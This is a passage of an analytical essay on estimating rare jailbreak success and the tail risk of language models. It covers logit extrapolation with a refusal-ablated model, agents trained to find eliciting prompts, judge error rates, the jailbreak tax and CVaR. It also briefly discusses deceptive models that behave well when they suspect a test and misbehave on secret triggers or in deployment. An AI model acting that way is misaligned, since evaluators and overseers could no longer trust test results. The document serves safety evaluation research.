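Developers often have versions of a model with less safety training. Pernice and Aranguri, of MIT and the AI company Goodfire, use one in a method they call logit path extrapolation. They take Qwen 3 4B and a copy with its refusal direction removed, and blend the logits, the raw scores from which each model calculates next-word probabilities:

$$\ell_\alpha=\alpha\,\ell_{\text{original}}+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{unsafe}}$$

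At $\alpha=0$ the blend is the unsafe copy, and at $\alpha=1$ it is the original model. They measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request at values of $\alpha$ where compliance is still common enough to count. Once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as $\alpha$ increases, and they extend that line to $\alpha=1$ to forecast the original model's rate. If the rate were 10% at $\alpha=0.6$, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, the forecast would be 1 in 100,000.

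Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100, separating those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never would. The method matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling. But sorting requests into two groups is easier than estimating their rates. The importance sampling in this comparison also used the unsafe copy without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found important. And nothing guarantees a straight line, as Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge. The forecast will be too high if the model has a safeguard that only takes effect near $\alpha=1$, and too low if it has a flaw that appears only there.

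### Bounding a behaviour from below

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, searches for prompts that bring out a rare behaviour, then bounds how often it occurs. According to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the lab trained AI agents to write realistic prompts that draw chosen behaviours from open-weight models, including Llama and Qwen. An agent learns almost nothing if every prompt fails. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a Transluce researcher explains that answers from a separate proposal model provide a smoother reward, which the lab calls the propensity bound (PRBO).

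*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) gives the formula. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ from the proposal, the reward is

$$\lambda S(x,y)+\log p(y\mid x)-\log q(y\mid x)$$

$S$ measures how well the answer fits the behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that score. The other two terms lower the reward for answers that the proposal is far more likely to give than the tested model is. A prompt's reward can therefore rise when the prompt makes the tested model more likely to give a bad answer, long before it gives one.

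The link to a probability is easiest to see if every answer from the proposal shows the behaviour. Since the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average,

$$\log\Pr(\text{behaviour})\ge\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log p(y\mid x)-\log q(y\mid x)\right]$$

In the earlier example, a proposal that gave answers A and B half the time each would put the bound at 0.008%, close to the true 0.01%. One that always gave B would put it at 0.002%.

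A high bound is a good reason to hold a model back, since the behaviour happens at least that often on that prompt (apart from sampling error). A low bound can't clear a model, because it may only mean that the proposal was poor. The bound also doesn't measure how often users would write such a prompt.

### How far the methods reach

The table compares what each method needs with where researchers have tried it.

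| Method | Access to the tested model | Models tested | Probabilities in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with steering | Weights | Five open chat models | Checked down to about 1 in 10,000 |
| GA-AMLS | Activations | One to four layers | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion |
| Weighted Ensemble | Activations | Open models up to 8 billion parameters | About 1 in 80,000 on the smallest, 1 in 400 on Llama-3.1-8B |
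| RARETRAP | Prompts and answers | Ten open models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Estimates down to about 1 in 4,300 |
| Logit path extrapolation | Logits, plus a less safe version | Qwen 3 4B | Sorts requests at about 1 in 100,000 |
| Propensity bound | Probability of a given answer | Open models | Lower bounds only |

A developer has all this access to its own models, so the requirements in the second column mainly limit outside evaluators. The size of the models is a bigger concern. Only RARETRAP covers leading commercial models, and it doesn't measure harmful content.

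How small a probability must be measured depends on the release gate. An attacker who tries one query 10,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one success if the query succeeds 1 time in 10,000, and a 1% chance if it succeeds 1 time in a million. Importance sampling already works for rates near 1 in 10,000, so it could help with a gate on success after many attempts. A gate on a billion queries requires measuring rates near 1 in 100 billion, which are ten million times lower than those Angell and colleagues could check.

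Importance sampling is also harder for long answers, because each weight is a product of one ratio per token and small differences build up. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently by about 0.05, the weights after 10,000 tokens typically vary by a factor of about 150 in either direction, and a few samples dominate the estimate. Letting the original model take over early avoids much of this problem if the opening words largely determine whether the answer is harmful, which may not be true of a model that reasons at length before it answers. Angell and colleagues give formulas for reasoning models and for conversations, but haven't tested them.

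The estimate also depends on the judge's accuracy. If a judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000 and the true failure rate is one in a million, about 99% of the flagged answers are false alarms and the estimate is about 100 times too high. After 10,000 samples, false alarms alone would give 63% of queries at least one flagged answer, which is uncomfortably close to Llama-3.1-8B's 74%.

False alarms probably don't explain most of that result, since the same judge flagged any of Olmo-3-7B's answers on only 17.9% of queries. If false alarms were equally likely on every query, their rate on Olmo's answers could be at most about 2 in 100,000. Llama's refusals might be misread more often, but the rate would have to be several times higher to account for most of the result. A developer would still need people to check the flagged answers before relying on estimates much below 1 in 10,000.

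A judge can also miss harm. ARC plans to have a weaker but trusted AI system judge each action, with extra time and the chance to question the stronger system. If the judge catches a kind of catastrophe only occasionally, the estimated risk will be too low but may still show that something is wrong. If the judge can never recognise that kind of catastrophe, its estimated risk will be zero however carefully the tester samples.

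### Attackers who adapt and models that notice tests

Each estimate applies to a fixed query or a stated source of queries, but attackers look for new queries. Even harmless rewording changed some estimates by a factor of a million, and CAISI's new attacks on agents worked far more often than existing ones.

One response is to estimate the success rate of the search itself, which is ARC's idea of treating the red team as a random process. Pernice and Aranguri suggest a practical version, in which evaluators would run an entire automated red-teaming procedure against each blend of the safe and unsafe models, record whether it finds anything harmful, and extrapolate to the original model. As far as I know, nobody has published such a test. It would cover attackers who adapt in the ways the procedure does, but not someone who invents a new kind of attack after release. We can't estimate how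 likely that is by sampling from the old kinds.

A model that behaves well because it suspects a test is a harder case, and ARC's argument for estimation partly rests on it. A deceptive model that is very good at recognising tests will still make an occasional mistake, so it would behave catastrophically far more often than a harmless model does by accident. The estimate would only have to be good enough to distinguish the two. ARC relies on this weaker goal because accurate estimates are computationally infeasible in general (the problem is at least NP-hard).

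But the argument fails if the model misbehaves only when it receives a signal that testers can't produce. ARC's examples include the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model predicts somebody will solve later. Testers would then need to predict the model's future inputs as well as the model can.

Current methods may miss less exotic cases too. Removing a model's refusal direction makes it more willing to answer harmful requests, but there is no obvious reason it would bring out sabotage that the model commits only in real deployments. The estimate for such sabotage would look precise but be far too low, as in the example where the proposal almost never gives answer A.

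### What would settle the question

The most direct test would be to publish estimates for a current model with all its safeguards on and then check them against a very large sample of answers. A developer could choose 1,000 dangerous queries with estimated failure rates averaging one in a million, and draw 10,000 plain answers to each. If the estimates are right, those ten million answers should contain about ten harmful ones. If people checked the flagged answers and found that none were harmful, or that 50 were, that would show the estimates were wrong. At Anthropic's list prices for Claude Fable 5.2, and with the answer length assumed earlier, the sampling would cost about $216,000, which is a lot for an academic group but not for a leading developer.

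Success would show that the method works for ordinary refusals at that rarity. To test it on hidden behaviour, one team could train several models to misbehave under secret conditions at known, very low rates, and mix them with clean models. A second team would estimate the rates without knowing the conditions or which models were flawed. If the second team could reliably identify the flawed models at rates near one in a million, a release gate could reasonably set a maximum acceptable estimate. If it missed most of them, a high estimate would still be a reason to delay release, but a low one shouldn't count in favour of release where hidden behaviour is the concern.

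## Whether counting any success exaggerates trivial failures

A red team that searches hard enough for rare failures will also report some that don't matter. Under a coverage count, one apparent success in thousands of attempts is enough to mark a goal as broken. That success may be a judge's mistake, an answer to a harmless request, or an answer so unreliable that no attacker could use it. Critics of these measures think such cases make up much of the reported danger. Defenders reply that an attacker may need only one good answer to cause the worst harms.

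### How false alarms build up

Suppose a share $\alpha$ of attempts truly succeed. The judge flags a share $t$ of the real successes (its true positive rate) and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the failures (its false positive rate). Chouldechova and colleagues give the success rate that the red team should expect to report from single attempts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reported ASR@1}]=t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha)$$

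If $f$ is 0.5%, false alarms add at most half a percentage point to the average. To extend the formula to $N$ attempts, apply it to each goal separately. The chance that the judge flags one attempt at goal $i$ is $r_i=t\,p_i+f(1-p_i)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reported ASR@}N]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-r_i)^N\right]$$

For a perfectly safe goal, $p_i$ is zero, so $r_i$ equals $f$. If $f$ is 0.5%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent attempts is $1-0.995^{100}$, or about 39%.

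| False positive rate | Safe goals marked broken, 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |

A judge's false positives can change a release decision. In the earlier example, the red team made 100 attempts per goal and achieved 10 goals against System A and about 63 against System B, so A passed a gate that allowed 20. With a judge that catches every real success but wrongly counts 0.5% of failures as successes, the red team would report about 45 goals for A and 78 for B, and both systems would fail.

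Missed successes affect a maximum less than an average. A judge that misses a third of real successes lowers the average by a third. But if 5% of attempts at a goal succeed, that judge still has a 97% chance of flagging at least one real success in 100 attempts.

These figures assume that the judge's errors are independent. If the judge instead misreads one odd style of refusal that the model uses on only a few goals, the false alarms will be concentrated on those goals and inflate coverage much less.

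### How often judges are wrong

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of responses. The best was JADES, which splits a request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each. Its false positive rate was 5.8% on one set and 3.9% on the other. At 3.9%, about 98% of goals on which the model never failed would still have at least one attempt wrongly marked as a success after 100 independent attempts.

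The judge's error rate is probably below 3.9% in real tests of a well-defended model. The set that produced that figure contains no refusals, only responses with some substance, which are the hardest to judge. Most failed attempts against a well-defended model end in a plain refusal, which a good judge rarely misreads. The earlier calculation for Olmo-3-7B put false alarms at no more than about 2 in 100,000 answers, if they were equally likely on every query. A developer therefore has to measure the judge's error rate on answers from the system being tested.

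The judge's error rates can also vary between systems, which can make two equally safe systems look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the attacks on each system truly succeed, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. On one system it catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the reported success rate is 46%. On the other it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. When Hughes and colleagues had people check the automatic grader in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, its false positive rate also depended on the model, and was 43% for one with the circuit-breaker defence.

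The choice of judge can affect an attack's measured success rate more than the choice of attack. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) scored the same attack with different judge models and found success rates from 6% to 88%. In one of its examples of a judging error, a model was asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent and wrote a warning to parents instead. A simple check for refusal phrases counted the warning as a successful jailbreak.

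In their alternative, a model sees only the response and writes down the request that it would answer, leaving out anything the response merely repeats or refuses. A second query produces five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different. The response counts as a success if, in most comparisons with a decoy, the reconstruction is the closer match to the original request. This cut the spread between judge models from 82 percentage points to 12. The method misses some real successes, especially answers too incomplete to reveal what the user asked, so a low count is weaker evidence of safety than a high count is of danger.

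Some other judges miss far more. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on 596 responses with human labels. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful responses, but about one in six of its flags was wrong. Three small general-purpose chat models caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful responses, although between 81% and 94% of their flags were correct. Gao didn't tune the chat models' instructions, so better prompts might help. If an attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 63%, but the model that caught 6% would have only about a 6% chance of correctly flagging one.

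### Requests that were never harmful

Even a perfect judge of compliance will exaggerate the danger if the goals are harmless. The study of 17 jailbreak methods described earlier used 160 requests, ten for each of 16 kinds of content that AI companies' policies restrict. When each request was sent once without a jailbreak, 31% succeeded on the most resistant model and 52% on the least resistant. In some categories, between 80% and 94% succeeded.

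When Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests, they found that many would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading. One asked how the subscription model of adult websites works. The study had also reported success rates above 80% for political requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political uses. Chouldechova and colleagues judged one of the ten requests behind that finding a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly allowed.

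If a share $b$ of the goals is harmless and the model rightly helps with all of them, measured coverage is $b+(1-b)c$, where $c$ is coverage on the harmful goals. With 20% harmless goals and 10% coverage on the harmful ones, the red team would report 28%. Including harmless goals inflates averages too, but it is most damaging to a rule under which any success blocks release, because the model's answer to one harmless question, such as one about website subscriptions, could then hold it back.

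The remedy is to have people who know the policy check every goal before the test. A high success rate without a jailbreak is a good reason to recheck a goal, but it doesn't prove the goal is harmless, since the model may be unsafe. A developer that removes goals only after seeing the results could also remove those with embarrassing results.

### Ten verdicts out of ten

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose a stricter test called Consistency for Attack Success. A jailbreak prompt counts only if all $k$ evaluations find harm:

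$$\text{CAS}(r,k)=\prod_{j=1}^{k}r_j$$

Here $r_j$ is 1 if evaluation $j$ finds harm and 0 otherwise. This reverses the logic of ASR@N, which needs only one success. If each evaluation independently finds harm with the same probability, the two rules differ enormously:

| Chance that one evaluation finds harm | At least one of ten | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 1 in $10^{20}$ |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
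| 90% | nearly 100% | 35% |
| 99% | nearly 100% | 90% |

The experiments used four attacks on five open models of up to 70 billion parameters, with two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, as judges. Requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. For the strongest attack, it fell from 96% to 80%.

Monteuuis and colleagues describe this difference as inflation in the usual success rate. But the difference disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts, so it came from noise in the judge rather than unreliability in the attacks. A judge without randomness can still be wrong, and it will repeat the same mistake ten times.

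Requiring unanimity also discards real successes. If the judge flags a harmful answer 90% of the time, ten independent checks will all flag it only 35% of the time. A majority vote over the same ten verdicts would almost always flag it.

Using several different judges doesn't solve the problem. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that one automated judge had already flagged. Other judges did little better than chance at separating the real successes from the false alarms, and on some goals nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer. Responses that one judge has already misclassified are unusually hard, so the result is weak evidence about accuracy on ordinary refusals, but a coverage count depends on exactly these hard responses.

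The same labels support the complaint about maximums. In one comparison, Best-of-N jailbreaking had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flags that were correct. They recommend collecting several flagged answers per goal instead of stopping at the first.

### What a jailbroken answer is worth

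An answer can be harmful in intent but incorrect. Schwinn and colleagues, for example, label faulty instructions as harmful if the model was trying to comply. Measuring usefulness directly is hard because only an expert can judge whether weapon instructions would work, and even an expert may not know whether the model could have done better without the jailbreak.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, which have known answers. They then jailbroke the models and measured the share of the original accuracy that was lost:

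$$\text{jailbreak tax}=\frac{\text{original accuracy}-\text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

The loss was as high as 92% for some attacks and close to zero for others, even when both got past the refusals nearly every time. Counting non-refusals would make them look equally dangerous.

More capable models lose less performance when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with harmless biology questions. The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort. The strongest attack reduced Opus 4.6's performance by 2%, and it also got past Anthropic's deployed filters on at least 92% of a small set of harmful prompts.

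Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbroken answers being poor when arguing that a model is safe. Their evidence covers only one family of models, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past current filters. In a preliminary test on a task with many actions, the average loss in performance was 40%, so jailbreaks may still greatly reduce performance on long projects. For single questions, though, the objection that jailbroken answers are useless is weakening as models improve, and Opus 4.6 is no longer among the most capable.

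### Checking successes by hand

Defenders of the maximum can have people read each answer an automated judge flags, rather than trust the judge. With 100 safe goals, 100 attempts at each and a false positive rate of 0.5%, that means reading about 50 answers.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. When Schwinn and colleagues checked 90 labels from hired workers, they agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful. If a reviewer wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms, the combined false positive rate is 0.025%, and the share of safe goals marked broken after 100 attempts falls from 39% to about 2.5%. After 10,000 attempts, that share would still be 92%, and there would be some 5,000 false alarms to read. A very large search therefore needs a better judge or a second independent reviewer.

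OpenAI used human review before releasing ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Sixteen red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 179 submissions, including some they considered safe but worth examining. OpenAI reports that 16 submissions exceeded its internal risk thresholds. For each one, it either fixed the problem or decided after manual review that the content was allowed. It didn't say how many fell into each group, so outsiders can't tell how often review overturned a finding. A developer that reviews its own failures also has a motive to call them allowed, which is a good reason to include outside reviewers.

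Reviewing flagged answers can't find harmful ones that the judge missed, so the red team also has to check a random sample of unflagged answers, especially if its judge is as insensitive as the chat models in Gao's test.

Developers can also define a successful attack as one that produces a response useful for causing harm. In one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI scores responses on whether they could meaningfully help someone cause harm. The model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all $n$ attempts. This test is as strict as taking the maximum, but it excludes responses that comply without giving meaningful help, provided the scorer can distinguish them from harmful ones.

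### When one success is enough

Requiring repeated success makes sense when the claim is that an attack is reliable. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for one prompt that could get all ten of its biology and chemistry questions answered. A prompt that works once by luck wouldn't reliably help an attacker with a long project. OpenAI expects serious biological misuse to take weeks or months of persistent probing, during which it may ban the user.

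But an attacker who can retry doesn't need a reliable prompt. In the earlier example of a 20-step project, a 60% chance of a good answer at each step gave a 0.004% chance of completing all 20. If the attacker can try each step five times and recognise a good answer, the chance rises to $(1-0.4^5)^{20}$, or about 81%.

How much a rare success matters depends on whether the attacker can recognise it. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99 times in 100 and gives correct instructions once. The attacker can ignore the refusals and keep the instructions, so the low success rate offers almost no protection. Now suppose the model answers every time, but 99 of the 100 answers contain plausible mistakes. The success rate is still 1%, but it offers some protection because a novice has no easy way to find the correct answer, and testing each one in a laboratory could take years.

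Mistakes in a model's answers offer little protection against hacking, because an attacker can run the code and see whether it works. An expert chemist may also spot mistakes that a novice would miss.

A rule that requires repeated success can hide the danger of a harm that can happen only once and can't be undone. Suppose a red team makes 100 attempts per goal with the 0.5% false positive rate. Requiring three flags instead of one lowers the share of safe goals marked broken from 39% to 1.4%. But if 1% of attempts at a goal truly succeed, the rule will miss that goal about 81% of the time. Such a rule is reasonable for insults or clumsy scam letters, where the total damage depends on how often the model fails, but poor for instructions that could kill thousands of people.

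For catastrophic goals, it makes more sense to repeat the checking than the attack. Several experts can examine the same answer independently, and if they agree that it would work, the goal counts as achieved, even if nobody can reproduce the answer. Failed replays are also weak evidence against an attack, because after 20 failures in a row, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still about 14%.

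Unreliable attacks may also become more reliable. When Monteuuis and colleagues kept only prompts that had passed ten checks during the search, the share that passed ten later checks rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. Some of that gain probably comes from choosing answers that the judge flags easily, but a real attacker could use similar selection to turn a lucky prompt into a dependable one.

### Evidence that would decide it

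A developer could measure how much of its coverage count is false by running its usual test and having experts review every answer the judge flagged, plus a random sample of unflagged ones, without knowing which were which. If coverage of the gravest goals barely changed after the review, false alarms would be a weak reason to reject the maximum. If the experts found no harmful answers for most of the goals counted as broken, developers shouldn't base release decisions on unreviewed counts. The developer would have to publish results for each system and each number of attempts, because the errors depend on both.

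Testing whether one good answer is enough for a novice requires a different experiment. Researchers could choose harmless laboratory or engineering tasks, give untrained people one correct set of instructions mixed with many plausible wrong ones, and measure how often they complete the task. They could then vary the share of correct instructions and let some participants ask the model follow-up questions.

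OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent included a simpler study, in which novices took quizzes on two biological agents with or without the system. Average scores were 50.5% with it and 44.7% without it on one quiz, and 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it on the other. But the novices used the product with its safeguards on, and OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, so the results are little evidence of how much one successful jailbreak would help a novice. A single confirmed success should count in full against a model if novices in the proposed experiment could usually pick out a rare correct answer. If they usually failed, consistency should get some weight for harms that only a novice would need help to cause.

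## What heavy-tailed harm does to averages and tail measures

How much one successful attack should count depends on the harm it could do. The two-system example used only two severities, 1 and 10,000, but real harms cover a wide range. Whether a developer can estimate expected harm from a sample at all depends on how quickly harms become rarer as they become more severe.

This problem arises when a developer weights successes by severity. It doesn't affect the average success rate, where each attempt counts as 0 or 1 and no single one can dominate.

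### Pareto tails

The standard model of heavy-tailed harm is the Pareto distribution. If $\theta$ is the smallest harm it covers, the chance that a harm $X$ exceeds $x$ is

$$\Pr(X>x)=\left(\frac{\theta}{x}\right)^{\alpha},\qquad x\ge\theta$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. Raising the size threshold tenfold makes harms above it 1,000 times rarer if the index is 3, but only ten times rarer if the index is 1.

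The mean of a positive quantity is the area under the curve of $\Pr(X>x)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[X]=\theta+\int_\theta^\infty\left(\frac{\theta}{x}\right)^{\alpha}dx=\frac{\alpha\,\theta}{\alpha-1}\qquad\text{if }\alpha>1$$

If $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the integral is infinite. When $\alpha$ is exactly 1, every tenfold range of harm adds the same amount to the integral. For example, harms between 10 and 100 times the minimum add as much as those between 100 and 1,000 times, and these ranges continue without end.

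The same formula gives the share of expected harm that comes from the worst fraction $r$ of events. Those events start at $\theta r^{-1/\alpha}$, and their average is $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ times that starting point. Multiplying by $r$ and dividing by the overall mean leaves

$$\text{share}=r^{\,1-1/\alpha}$$

The worst 0.1% of events account for 1% of expected harm when the index is 3, and 53% when it is 1.1. The table gives harms as multiples of the minimum harm. Its last two columns show VaR and CVaR, the tail measures explained below.

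| Tail index | Mean | Share from the worst 1 in 1,000 | VaR at 99% | CVaR at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1% | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3% | 10 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 10% | 22 | 65 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 53% | 66 | 724 |
| 1 | infinite | undefined | 100 | infinite |
| 0.7 | infinite | undefined | 720 | infinite |

### Why the sample average usually looks too safe

Suppose a developer could learn the true harm from each of 500 successful attacks, and that these harms follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.1. The chance that none of the 500 falls in the worst thousandth of the distribution is $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%. Samples with no attacks from that worst thousandth average about 5 times the minimum harm, whereas the true mean is 11 times the minimum.

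Even a sample that includes one of these events usually gives too low an average. A single event would have to cause about 3,000 times the minimum harm to raise the average from 5 to 11, and only about 7% of samples contain an event that large. Even counting samples with several smaller extremes, the average is too low roughly nine times in ten. In the remaining cases it can be far too high, so the estimate can be right on average over many samples and still mislead almost everyone who takes just one.

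With a tail index of 3, missing the worst thousandth of events would lower the average by only about 1%, so 500 events would be plenty. The right sample size therefore depends on the tail index, which the developer has to estimate from the same data.

Error bars can fail even when the mean is finite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) explains that the standard theory behind them requires a finite variance, which a Pareto distribution has only if its index is above 2. At an index of 1.5, a developer can still calculate an average and a standard error, but there is no stable true value for the standard error to estimate.

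### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) at 99% is the smallest amount that losses stay at or below with a probability of at least 99%. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. At a general level $p$,

$$\text{VaR}_p=\min\{t:\Pr(L\le t)\ge p\},\qquad \text{CVaR}_p=\frac{1}{1-p}\int_p^1\text{VaR}_u\,du$$

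where $L$ is the loss. In the two-system example, let $L$ be the harm from one attempt at a randomly chosen goal. An attempt against System A does harm of 1 with a probability of 5%. An attempt against System B does harm of 1 with a probability of 0.99%, and harm of 10,000 with a probability of 0.01%.

At 99%, A's VaR is 1 because more than 1% of attempts against it do harm. B's is 0 because exactly 99% of attempts against it fail, so a gate on VaR would favour B. The worst 1% of attempts against A each do harm of 1, so A's CVaR is also 1. The worst 1% of attempts against B are the successful ones, so B's CVaR is their average harm, $(0.0099\times1+0.0001\times10{,}000)/0.01\approx101$.

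| Level | VaR, System A | VaR, System B | CVaR, System A | CVaR, System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 99% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 101 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 99.995% | 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

B's VaR stays at 0 or 1 until the level passes 99.99%, then jumps to 10,000, while its CVaR rises gradually. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) proves that CVaR changes continuously with the level, so a small change in level can't suddenly reverse the verdict.

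They also warn about a common shortcut, which averages all losses at or above the VaR. It works for smooth distributions but not for data with many identical values, such as red-team results, which are mostly zeros. B's VaR at 99% is 0, so the shortcut averages every attempt and gives 1.01 instead of 101.

### Coherent risk measures

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible risk measure should have, and called measures that have them coherent. In terms of losses, they are:

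- A position that never loses more than another has no greater risk.
- Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- Adding a certain loss raises the risk by exactly that amount.
- The risk of two positions together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

VaR can violate the last property, subadditivity. Suppose a developer has two products, and each independently has a 0.8% chance per year of an incident that costs $100 million. The 99% VaR is zero for each product. But the chance of at least one incident is about 1.6%, so the VaR for both products together is $100 million. A developer could pass a VaR limit just by assessing its products separately. CVaR is $80 million for each product and about $101 million for both together, which is less than the $160 million sum of the separate values.

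Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR is coherent for any distribution with a finite mean loss. It's also easier to minimise. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that

$$\text{CVaR}_p=\min_t\left\{t+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(L-t,0)]}{1-p}\right\}$$

so an algorithm can reduce CVaR without first calculating VaR. They later extended their approach to distributions with jumps in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002).

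*Subadditivity re–examined* finds that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications, and concludes that coherence alone is no reason to adopt a more complicated measure. A simpler objection to using VaR for a release gate is that it ignores how bad the losses beyond the threshold are. B's VaR at 99% would still be zero even if its severe goal were a million times as bad as a minor one.

### When the mean is infinite

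If the mean is infinite, the CVaR is too. The mean is 99% of the average over ordinary cases plus 1% of the CVaR at 99%, and the average over ordinary cases can't exceed the VaR, which is finite. VaR stays finite in that case, but its failure of subadditivity is also at its worst. For independent Pareto losses with the same index of 1 or less, Chen and Wang report that the VaR of the total is at least the sum of the separate VaRs, at every level.

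Any actual sample still has a finite average and a finite CVaR, so a developer can calculate both without noticing that the true values are infinite. Both figures keep growing as the sample does. With a tail index of 0.7, ten times as many events typically raise the average by a factor of about 2.7. Extra testing usually makes an average more precise without pushing it up, but averages lose this advantage when harm is this heavy-tailed.

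Real harm can't be infinite, because the money and lives that can be lost are limited. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) describes two ways to model this limit, cutting the distribution off at some level or giving it a lighter tail at very high levels of harm. Either makes the mean finite, but Chen and Wang caution that the results can depend on the correction or even mislead. With an index of 0.7 and a cap at a million times the minimum harm, the mean is about 208 times the minimum. Raising the cap to ten million times the minimum doubles the mean to about 417. At an index of 3, the same change makes almost no difference to the mean.

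A developer can still compare two systems when their harm has no finite mean. Chen and Wang suggest comparing losses at each percentile and adding up the differences. If a new safeguard makes every level of harm less likely, the protected system is better by this rule, whatever the tail index. The rule helps less with the release decision, which requires weighing the system's harm against its benefits.

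### The dismal theorem

Economists have argued about this kind of decision in the context of climate change, where Martin Weitzman published what he called the dismal theorem in 2009. Suppose a disaster cuts future consumption to $e^{-Y}$ of its normal level, where $Y$ is uncertain. In a standard economic model, the value of an extra unit of consumption then is proportional to $e^{\eta Y}$, where $\eta$ measures aversion to risk. If people have to learn how variable $Y$ is from limited data, their probability distribution for $Y$ has a heavy tail. The average of $e^{\eta Y}$ is then infinite, which implies that people should give up an unlimited amount today to secure a little more consumption after a disaster.

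Applying the theorem to a release decision would make the loss from shipping an unsafe system, $L_{\text{ship}}$, infinite. The expected-loss rule would then forbid release whenever the probability that the system is unsafe is above zero, even if its safeguards were excellent. If holding the system back could also cause an unlimited loss, for example by delaying a defence against a pandemic, both options would have infinite expected loss and the rule could not choose between them.

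Critics, including William Nordhaus, replied that the result depends on special assumptions. In the model, harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, so it would justify unlimited spending to remove even a tiny chance of ruin, and almost nobody acts that way. Weitzman accepted that limiting the worst outcome makes the answer finite, but argued that the answer then depends heavily on where the limit is set, as it does with the capped Pareto distribution.

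An infinite expected harm doesn't justify blocking every release, but a finite estimate isn't trustworthy if it doubles whenever someone raises an arbitrary cap on harm. A developer should at least publish the estimate under several caps. If the decision changes from one plausible cap to another, the estimate isn't enough to base the decision on.

### Tail measures for language models

*SHARP* applies CVaR to social harms. Three judge models scored the answers of 11 models to 901 socially sensitive prompts. They gave scores from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The method combines these four scores, $h_1$ to $h_4$, into one "log-risk" per prompt:

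$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{4}\log(1-h_i)$$

It then reports the mean and the CVaR at 95%, which is the average over the worst 45 or so prompts. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

| Model | Mean log-risk | CVaR at 95% | Share of total from the worst 5% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 38% |
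| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 19% |

The paper's main results don't support the claim in its abstract that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in tail risk. The averages for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro differ by 3%, and their CVaRs by 8%. The two measures rank all 11 models in the same order, except that these two swap places. The averages also vary more across models than the CVaRs do. The highest average is 14 times the lowest, compared with 5 times for CVaR. In this data, basing release decisions on CVaR would lead to nearly the same choices as basing them on the average.

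The last column gives a better reason to watch the tail. The model with the lowest average has the most concentrated risk, over half of which comes from 5% of prompts. If this pattern holds more widely, averages will be less informative about where the remaining risk lies as models improve.

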